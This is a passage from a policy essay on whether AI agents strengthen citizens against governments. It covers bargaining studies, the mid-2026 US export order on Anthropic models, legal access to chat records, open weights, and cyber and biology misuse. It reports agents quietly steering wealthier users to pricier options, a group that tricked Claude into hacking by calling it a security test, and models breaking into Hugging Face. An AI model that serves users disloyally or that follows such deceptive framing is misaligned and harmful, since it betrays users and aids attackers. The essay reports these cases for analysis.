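Patience may matter more than skill. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied simulated talks between suppliers and customers. When both models came from the same company, the more capable one took a larger share whether it was buying or selling, largely by holding out longer. When the models came from different companies, the more capable one did not always win. A claimant who is behind with her rent can't wait for months as a ministry often can, however good her agent is.

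All these experiments concern buying and selling. A shopper can reject an offer and go to another shop, but someone claiming benefits has only one office to deal with. Published rules may make a weak agent more useful against a government than in a market. However, the government can change those rules, which may make even a strong agent less useful.

The same difference weakens one proposed remedy. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes proposals to provide everyone with a basic agent, or to certify agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. According to the paper, the problem is unlikely to be easy to solve, though agents are likely to reduce online platforms' power over their users. Matching agents by ability might work among traders, but a citizen can't choose to deal with a weaker tax office. A basic agent for everyone would help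 her more, provided the government didn't control it.

### Agents that work against their users

People may do best when they let an agent act alone. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied a bargaining game in which people traded coloured chips with the help of an AI adviser, coach or delegate. It found an advantage for delegates, which traded on people's behalf, and examined whether people with an adviser or coach had made the AI's proposals worse by changing them. But a person who hands over her decisions has fewer chances to notice that her agent is serving her badly.

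In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use what they know about their users against them. They invented 32 people who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each asked an agent for a flight, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme, in words that gave no hint of income. The agent recommended five of the 200 options in each category. Depending on the test, it could see nothing about the user, look up a profile or read some of the user's emails.

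In about 325,000 trials of 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier people without being told to consider wealth. The table shows the average difference between recommendations to rich and poor users for three of the models.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, when users asked for the cheapest |
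|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

More capable models were not reliably more loyal. Opus 4.8 had the largest overall effect, at 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for the newer GPT-5.5. Knowing about the user raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for rich users and lowered it by $51 for poor users.

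A rich traveller may well want a better seat, as Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge, so a difference in price does not by itself prove disloyalty. The last column is stronger evidence. When users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the cheapest flight, it recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. The models rarely mentioned such a trade-off. A firm price limit almost removed the difference for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

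The effect of hiding personal information depended on which information was hidden. Blocking access to financial details reduced the price differences between flights recommended to rich and poor users to about $10 to $20. Blocking employment details increased the difference in GPT-5.5's insurance recommendations by 40 per cent, apparently because the model then relied more on the remaining financial details. Some agents also inferred wealth from emails. Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $248 more to rich users than to poor ones after reading only two emails, but the difference fell to $59 when it could read the whole inbox.

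The users were invented and each made a single request, so people who correct their agents over several months might have a different experience. But Zhu and colleagues found something similar in their negotiations. Buying agents with large budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it, and their discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller than those of agents with the lowest budgets. In both studies, the agent served its user less well because it had information showing that the user could pay.

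Neither study involved a government. An agent with the same habit might advise a claimant with some savings to accept a low settlement, because she could manage without the rest. Researchers could test for this by giving agents identical benefit refusals for people with different bank balances and comparing how often the agents recommend an appeal. The records that make an agent useful would also interest the government, if it could access them.

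### Better results and less say

Users can also lose influence over the rules their agent works under, even when the agent is loyal and effective. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) examines this through the history of four earlier tools that promised to act for users: ad blockers, recommendation systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters.

Spam filtering is the clearest case. In its early years, volunteers kept public lists of computers that sent junk mail, and anyone who ran an email server could use the lists. They were sometimes unfair and blocked whole regions, but people could argue about them in open forums and ask to be removed. From the mid-2000s, criminals sent spam from huge networks of hijacked computers, and large email companies responded with AI filters trained on their customers' messages. Much less spam now reaches people's inboxes. But the companies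 don't explain why they block a message, and they discuss standards in an industry group whose members meet in private, so people have largely lost the organised means to contest the rules.

People who send email or run small servers lost the most, while ordinary readers mainly gained. Gamba and colleagues also leave open whether better filtering required this loss, since the old lists might have failed against industrial spam anyway. Their evidence does show that we can't judge from users' results whether people still have any say.

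Ad blockers have kept more of that capacity. Volunteers maintain lists of advertisers that anyone can read, copy and change. Google later changed Chrome's extension rules, citing security and speed, and limited what ad blockers could do. Users who object can switch to Firefox, which still supports the full version of the ad blocker uBlock Origin. Gamba and colleagues conclude that people can contest a tool's rules when they can see what it does, have somewhere independent to run it and belong to a community that treats the rules as open to argument.

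Personal agents may be moving in the opposite direction. Many connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that Anthropic released in late 2024 and later gave to the Agentic AI Foundation. AI and platform companies make up the foundation's governing board, and groups representing users have no formal role. Gamba and colleagues argue that these decisions are still recent enough to change.

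A comparable outcome for benefit claimants would be that an agent filed every claim correctly, but under rules that nobody could see or challenge. Each claimant might receive more money than before, but none could tell whether the benefits agency had tightened the rules for everyone.

### Whether agents can act together

Kulveit's point about coordination applies even if every agent is perfectly loyal. Suppose a benefits office wrongly withholds £400 from each of 1,000 people. A court case could recover the whole £400,000 and change the rule, but it would take a year. The office offers each person £300 today to drop out. An agent serving someone in debt should probably advise her to accept, and if most agents give the same advice, the case collapses. The office saves up to £100,000 and can apply the same rule next year.

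Agents could also make cooperation easier. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts by private agreement if bargaining cost them nothing. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, is hopeful about decentralised bargaining with AI in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. *The Coasean Singularity?* also expects agents to greatly reduce the cost of finding and negotiating deals, though the results depend partly on whether agents can work across platforms. In the benefits case, the agents could find the other 999 people within minutes and propose a binding agreement that nobody will settle unless the office changes the rule.

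One reader of Kulveit's post suggested that agents could coordinate much better than human negotiators if the people they served shared values. The claimants share an interest in the court case, but a claimant in urgent need would still want the £300 now. The agreement would need a hardship fund, like a union's strike fund, to pay her while she waited.

Another reader proposed that the government run an equally powerful agent for every citizen and let the agents debate in a kind of parliament. That would stop rich people from buying better representation, but the government would run every agent in a parliament meant to restrain it.

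### When AI makes appeals cheap

AI could give people more leverage over an agency by making it easy to appeal. Many people who would win an appeal never file one. In 2023, private insurers in Medicare Advantage, an American public health programme mainly for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment. According to the health policy organisation KFF, patients appealed against fewer than 12 per cent of the refusals, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Free tools such as Fight Health Insurance now draft appeals to American insurers.

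In a made-up example, a benefits office refuses 100,000 claims a year, 20,000 of them wrongly. Before AI, 10,000 people appeal, 4,000 of them with a valid case. Officials spend £200 on each appeal and always decide correctly. The spread of personal agents then raises appeals to 60,000, of which 16,000 are valid.

| The office's response | Appeals it decides | Valid appeals that succeed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
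| Before personal agents | 10,000 | 4,000 | £2 million |
| Officials decide every appeal | 60,000 | 16,000 | £12 million |
| AI decides at £5 each and finds three-quarters of the valid cases | 60,000 | 12,000 | £0.3 million |
| AI decides at £5 each and finds one-fifth of the valid cases | 60,000 | 3,200 | £0.3 million |
| Officials decide 10,000 appeals chosen at random | 10,000 | about 2,700 | £2 million |

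Claimants as a group gain a great deal if officials still decide every appeal, and they also gain if the office uses a fairly accurate AI instead. If the AI is poor, fewer people win than before, even though everyone gets a quick and polite reply. Limiting the number of appeals also leaves claimants worse off than they were without agents, because stronger cases now compete for places with thousands of weaker ones. Before agents, appealing took effort, and the people who did it tended to have stronger cases.

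Automation may also weaken claimants' bargaining power, even if more of them win their appeals and receive what the law entitles them to. When each appeal cost the office £200, it could save money by making better decisions in the first place, but at £5 an appeal it has much less reason to.

Governments have already responded in both ways in related areas. In 2025 the British government began using an AI tool called Consult to sort the public's responses to official consultations, starting with one in Scotland on cosmetic procedures. In July that year the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year because some were submitting very large numbers, possibly with the help of AI. One had sent more than 40 in a single round. The limit also applies to researchers who write their applications without AI. Neither case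 involves people appealing against the loss of an income they live on, and courts might not let an agency restrict the right to appeal so easily.

Claimants could get more leverage by pooling their refusals. With their consent, their agents could send the decisions to a welfare rights group, which could look for an error common to thousands of cases. The group could then challenge the faulty rule in a single court case, where the office would have to defend it in public, so that 16,000 people would not have to appeal separately to the office's AI.

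## Who can switch off, watch or alter the AI

Even a loyal and capable AI agent cannot protect a claimant if someone else turns it off during her appeal, reads what she told it or changes the advice it gives. A ministry that rents a model from a foreign company runs the same risks. If the same outsiders can interfere with the AI that both citizens and governments use, who keeps control of the AI may matter more than who receives it.

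### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations to help them defend their software.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as Bloomberg quoted the letter. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so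 it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models online.

The government argued that Fable had a dangerous flaw. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round the model's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and acted only when it refused. Lutnick's letter also mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

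Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as little more than asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its faults. Anthropic later ran the same test on other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted Fable back on sale. However, a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

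The legal basis was uncertain too. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Rozenshtein notes that they have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on American machines. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted existing law covered it.

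On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the licence requirements later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, after 18 days, and users worldwide regained access to Fable the next day.

### What citizens and governments lost

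The order cut off individual users in France as well as the French government. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The organisations that regained access on 26 June were all American. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

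Even some analysts at the US National Security Agency learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Some of the roughly 200 organisations that had tested an earlier preview of Mythos kept access to it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

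Governments can negotiate for access in ways that individuals cannot, but they did not always get it sooner. Ordinary Europeans had Fable back on 1 July. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the less restricted Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still had no access to its successor, Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A company can also refuse a government access without an order from Washington. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release, and Anthropic reportedly made that choice itself, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

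Some commentators think Europeans overreacted. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order was probably about security and was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. Americans lost access too, which supports his argument. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight, and that concern does not depend on Washington's motives.

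AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that the short-term harm was small because other models could do most of the same work. In the earlier bargaining example, losing all hosted access cut the citizens' share from 70 to 50. If they could switch to another model and their fallback fell from 50 to 45, their share would fall only to 67.5.

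Having several suppliers therefore protects citizens well if the same government can't stop them all. In late June, OpenAI also limited the release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. An American who moved to OpenAI after the government cut off her Anthropic model would still have depended on the same officials, even if she needed AI to challenge the government.

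### Warrants, court orders and licence conditions

A hosted model leaves records on the provider's machines. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. In the United States, police generally need a search warrant to get the text of someone's messages from a provider, but a subpoena can be enough for basic account details.

In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for a ChatGPT user's data. Homeland Security investigators were looking for a man who ran child-abuse websites. He had described some of his ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent, and the investigators asked OpenAI whose account they came from. Few people would object to that purpose, but an official who suspected that a critic had drafted a leaflet with a chatbot could use the same method to identify the critic, if a judge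 agreed.

Courts can also stop a company from deleting records. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users were not parties to the case. The government did not seek these records, but a prosecutor can also ask for conversations that a company has kept.

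The case closest to a citizen's dispute with the state is *United States v. Heppner*. A man under investigation for fraud used Claude to work out his defence and sent the results to his lawyers, and the FBI seized the documents in a search. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps conversations with a lawyer out of court, did not protect them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their data to the authorities. He added that the answer might have been different if a lawyer had told the man to use Claude. This reasoning may give the least protection to people who use a personal agent because they cannot afford a lawyer, although they have the most to gain from one.

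Altman proposed an "AI privilege" in 2025, arguing that talking to an AI should be as confidential as talking to a lawyer or doctor. The argument for it is that people already ask chatbots for legal and medical help, and will say less if a prosecutor may read the conversation. But a chatbot doesn't have a lawyer's duties to her client, or a licence it can lose for breaking them. A broad privilege might also help an AI company hide evidence that its product caused harm. A narrower law could protect only what a user asks while preparing a case or seeking medical help, and let the user, but not the company, claim the protection. Even that law would only control what courts accept as evidence, and might not stop an intelligence agency from reading the records or a foreign government from demanding them.

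Licence conditions can lead companies to keep new records. To obey the June order without disabling its models for everyone, Anthropic would have had to find out each user's nationality. SC Media UK reported that Fable returned with a nationality check, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention one. The company promised to tell the government quickly about significant patterns of misuse. It could do this without naming users, but people who depend on the service have no obvious way to check what the company shares.

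### How governments change what models say

The June dispute ended with a new filter, which Anthropic trained with the government's help and which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before. The service notifies these programmers, then passes their requests to an older model. This change was public and had a clear security purpose. But in a letter, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked what legal authority officials had for requesting changes to a model, "formally or informally", under threat of a penalty, and how they recorded such requests. An informal request, such as a phone call, is harder for citizens to challenge in court than a published rule because they may never learn of it.

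Governments can also influence AI models through what they buy. An executive order of July 2025 told US agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order applies only to federal purchases, but a company may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions.

Chinese rules go much further. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that might undermine the state. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions in Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3 per cent.

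The rules may not explain the whole difference, because Chinese models also learn from a censored internet. But the Chinese models were also more restrictive in English, where uncensored sources are plentiful, so their developers' choices probably matter too. Many of the models in the study are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A government can influence even models that it neither buys nor regulates. *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues, found a great deal of text from China's state-coordinated media in public collections of training data. Commercial models had memorised distinctive phrases from this material. When Waight and colleagues gave an open-weight model extra training on state media, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also answered the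 same questions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

The extra training is the best evidence that propaganda itself has an effect, because differences between two languages could also reflect culture. But that text was added deliberately, and the effect of the same text scattered through a huge training collection is harder to measure. A user can see a refusal and try another model. She is much less likely to notice a slightly more favorable description of a minister, and changing suppliers won't help if they all trained their models on the same articles.

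### Open-weight models as a safeguard

A developer cannot switch off or alter a model that someone has downloaded, and no company has a record of conversations held on the user's own computer. Users may also need an alternative when a company's models refuse their requests. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the U.S. Senate letter, Hugging Face had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because leading American models refused too many of its requests.

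How much a citizen gives up by relying on open weights depends on the task. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, on an index of many benchmarks. The gap in cyberattack skills was much wider in July 2026, when the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated break-in on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On a separate test with 41 software vulnerabilities, the most capable closed models, again with their safeguards off, achieved the most serious kind of break-in about 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did.

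For most other work, the gap seems smaller. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon.

But the best open models are too large to run well on ordinary home computers. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes. A top gaming graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a household would need 44 of them, which would cost roughly $88,000 in total at list price. At full power they would draw about 25 kilowatts, more than a typical British home's electricity connection can supply. A server with enough ordinary memory would cost less but run the model much more slowly.

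A household can run a model about a hundredth of that size. Willison (2026), a programmer, used a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 27 billion parameters on his laptop in November. Compressed in the same way, a model that size takes up about 14 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier, though it warned that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

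People could also share a larger machine. Chips in large clusters cost roughly $30,000 to $50,000 each, so the 64 that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost between $2 million and $3 million. A trade union with 100,000 members could buy them for about $20 to $30 per member, plus the cost of electricity and staff. Its members could then use a leading open model without a ministry or an AI company hosting it. They would have to trust the union with their records, and the police would know where the machine was.

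Renting the chips is cheaper, but it brings back export controls and an owner who can refuse service. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule is aimed at companies, and an individual's account would be far too small to matter. But data centres must now investigate who owns or controls their customers, which may make it harder to rent chips anonymously.

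### Pressure on the supply of open models

CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that open models attract customers because no country can suddenly ban them. That is roughly true of copies people already have. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski think published weights are similarly hard to control.

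New models are easier to stop, because a government only has to persuade or order a few developers not to publish them. Many of the strongest open models come from China, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing might restrict future ones, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. In the US, the five senators warned that unpredictable controls on American models would push customers towards Chinese ones, which they associated with censorship and espionage. Those worries could lead Congress to support American open models or to discourage Americans from using Chinese ones. The danger of misuse gives both governments another reason to limit what developers release.

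So far, American export law has not restricted open weights. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration covered only the weights of the most advanced closed models. The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

Downloading a model does not remove the political choices its developer trained into it. A citizen running DeepSeek on her own computer may still find that it refuses some questions because of Chinese regulation. But open weights allow other people to retrain the model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about subjects that China censors, and published the new version for others to download. Perplexity had its own view of what a neutral answer was, and users who disagreed could keep the original or make another version.

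### Who controls each form of AI

| Form of AI | Who can switch it off? | Who can read its records? | Who can alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosted model | The company and its home government; the user's own government can block the service | The company; its home government with a legal order; sometimes the user's own government | The company, possibly under pressure from its home government |
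| State-provided AI | The government that pays, the supplier, and the supplier's home government | The supplier; officials, if the contract or a legal order allows it | The supplier, on terms that the paying government can influence |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | The owner of the machines, or a government that regulates it; the user can take her copy elsewhere | The owner, unless technical protections prevent it; governments with a legal order | The user; the owner could tamper with it |
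| Open-weight model at home | Nobody from a distance; police could seize the computer | The user, and anyone who seizes or hacks the computer | The user, starting from what the developer trained into it |
| A government's own system | The government; foreign suppliers can withhold new chips and models | The government | The government |

State-provided AI, such as the chatbots in South Korea and Malta, gives the government that pays for it some power to switch it off, watch it and alter it, though an independent court or a well-written contract can limit that power. Citizens have no control over a government's own system unless the law gives it to them.

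The best choice for a citizen also depends on which government she fears. An American who uses an American hosted model relies on a company that her own government can search, regulate or shut down. A Turkish user of the same model is further from her government's reach. Turkey could block the website, but to read her conversations it might need help from the United States. Distance does not always protect people, however. Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023, and since 2022 an agreement between Britain and the United States has let British investigators of serious crimes send orders directly to American companies.

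A person can choose more than one row. A claimant could use a strong hosted model for most of her work and keep a smaller one on her laptop, along with her own copies of her documents. If she lost the hosted model in the middle of an appeal, she could finish the case with the smaller one. How well she could do that depends on how capable the smaller model is, so even a modest improvement in small open models could give her more bargaining power than a large improvement in the hosted model.

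## The new dangers each channel creates

Nobody can remotely switch off a model on a claimant's laptop, which makes it valuable to her but also to a criminal who downloads the same model. Giving AI to governments instead avoids some of that danger, but officials could use it to repress people, threaten other countries or seize power. These dangers could also weaken citizens' bargaining power, because a serious attack might lead a government to take their AI away, and a coup could leave them with nobody to bargain with.

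### Cyberattacks with an open model

Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours in one of ten attempts, according to tests by British and American government institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The institutes conclude that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. GLM-5.2, the best open model for such work a month earlier, reached step 11 on average, six steps short of Kimi K3.

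The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route for the attacker, so the test doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank. But the model might be capable of more than the test showed, because the institutes ran only a few evaluations and people can retrain a model once they have its weights. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

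The best closed models did much better with their safeguards off, but paying customers get them with the safeguards on. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The difference in ability may also be temporary. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute found the gap in cyber skills between open and closed models had shrunk during the year.

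Such attacks are becoming cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 estimate by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt at a similar simulated attack costs about £65. The centre also found that AI attackers are noisy and fairly easy to detect. The real campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software.

Keeping AI on company servers doesn't stop every attacker. In 2025, Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude, a hosted model, to attack about 30 organisations. The group had told Claude that the attacks were a security test, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the group had to check for results that Claude had made up. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could detect the campaign and investigate.

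### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the fear is that AI could teach an untrained person to do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. The participants worked without instruction for eight weeks on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. The rest could use only the internet.

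Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, though people with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

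This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into capable virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The participants had an equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. But a trained biologist might get more from AI than a novice, and the models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

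Even a modest increase in each person's chance of success could matter if more people try. In the trial, people with AI were more likely to start the tasks. Suppose 100 people attempt something dangerous and one succeeds. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and tripled the number of attempts, we would expect about four successes.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if such attempts became easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they need material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could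 have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

His hypothesis is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changed in important ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Three features of the present world make it vulnerable:

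- Police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No world authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group. In South Korea, with 52 million people, that would be more than 52 people. Threatening to punish them would not deter them, because they don't care enough about what happens to themselves. If each could destroy a city, the police would have to stop every one of them in advance.

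To show what that might take, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He doesn't recommend building the system and acknowledges that it could help despots survive a rebellion. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is moving in this direction and warned against relying too much on governance.

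Bostrom describes another kind of black ball that would make it dangerous to give AI only to governments, though his argument can seem to support doing so. This would be a technology that let whichever state attacked first destroy its rival and suffer little in return. Each state would then have reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to. Only an authority able to restrain governments could reliably prevent such a war. Surveillance of citizens would not, and Bostrom thinks it might make war worse by helping states to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

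### Resilience or restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to concentrate on making society harder to damage instead of restricting who can use AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a model often can't detect misuse. A shop and a fraudster may request a persuasive email in identical words. Defences therefore work better at the point of attack, for example in spam filters, web browsers and the checks companies make before selling dangerous biological material.

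They also expect AI to help defenders, who can search their own systems for faults before anyone else does. Programmers have done this for years with automated tools that find far more faults than a person could. Criminals can download many of the same tools, but defenders know their own systems better and can fix the faults they find.

Restriction, by contrast, relies on a single barrier. The methods for building capable models are widely known, and the cost keeps falling. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a society that relies on restriction will have few other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that restricting access can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most. They would use that time to strengthen defences.

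Resilience also has weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are poorly defended, and that the US government has been slow to help them. A state too weak to govern would struggle even more. Vaccines take months to develop and distribute, whereas a software company can repair a fault within days. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that open models, which they cautiously favour, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if anyone built one.

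The two sides agree more about preventing biological attacks than their general positions suggest. Bostrom proposes that a few closely supervised companies should make DNA to order, and that some laboratories should run background checks on their staff. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of orders and better tracking of dangerous materials. All these measures would make an attack harder without taking AI away from anyone.

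### How an attack could end open access

Both sides fear that wide access to AI could lead to a terrible attack, and then to emergency rule in response. Bostrom thinks that if terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public might well support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that neglect resilience now may have to impose harsher and less effective controls later.

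Some past controls lasted and others did not. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions online. The version that became law applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. American restrictions on encryption ended after court rulings and a change of policy.

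In response to this danger, Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might be less dangerous than one built in a panic. It could stay on standby, and several independent bodies might have to approve its use. But he recognises that this would mean building "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on. His critics Kapoor and Narayanan would rather reduce the harm that an attack can do, so that there is less demand for emergency powers afterwards.

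The bargaining model can illustrate how resilience benefits citizens. Suppose that only citizens have AI, so they receive 70 of the 100 points that cooperation produces. A serious attack would lead the government to take the AI for itself, cutting their share to 20. If the chance of such an attack is 5 per cent a year, there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one within ten years. Citizens' expected share after ten years is then about 50, the same as before AI. If better defences cut the yearly chance to 1 per cent, their expected share is about 65. In this example, spending on hospital computers and disease monitoring protects citizens' bargaining power even though it gives them no AI.

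Governments may restrict AI before any attack happens. The American government issued its June 2026 export order after a report of a flaw in a model's safeguards, and lifted it 18 days later. Restrictions imposed after an attack that killed thousands would probably last much longer.

### Seizing power with fewer people

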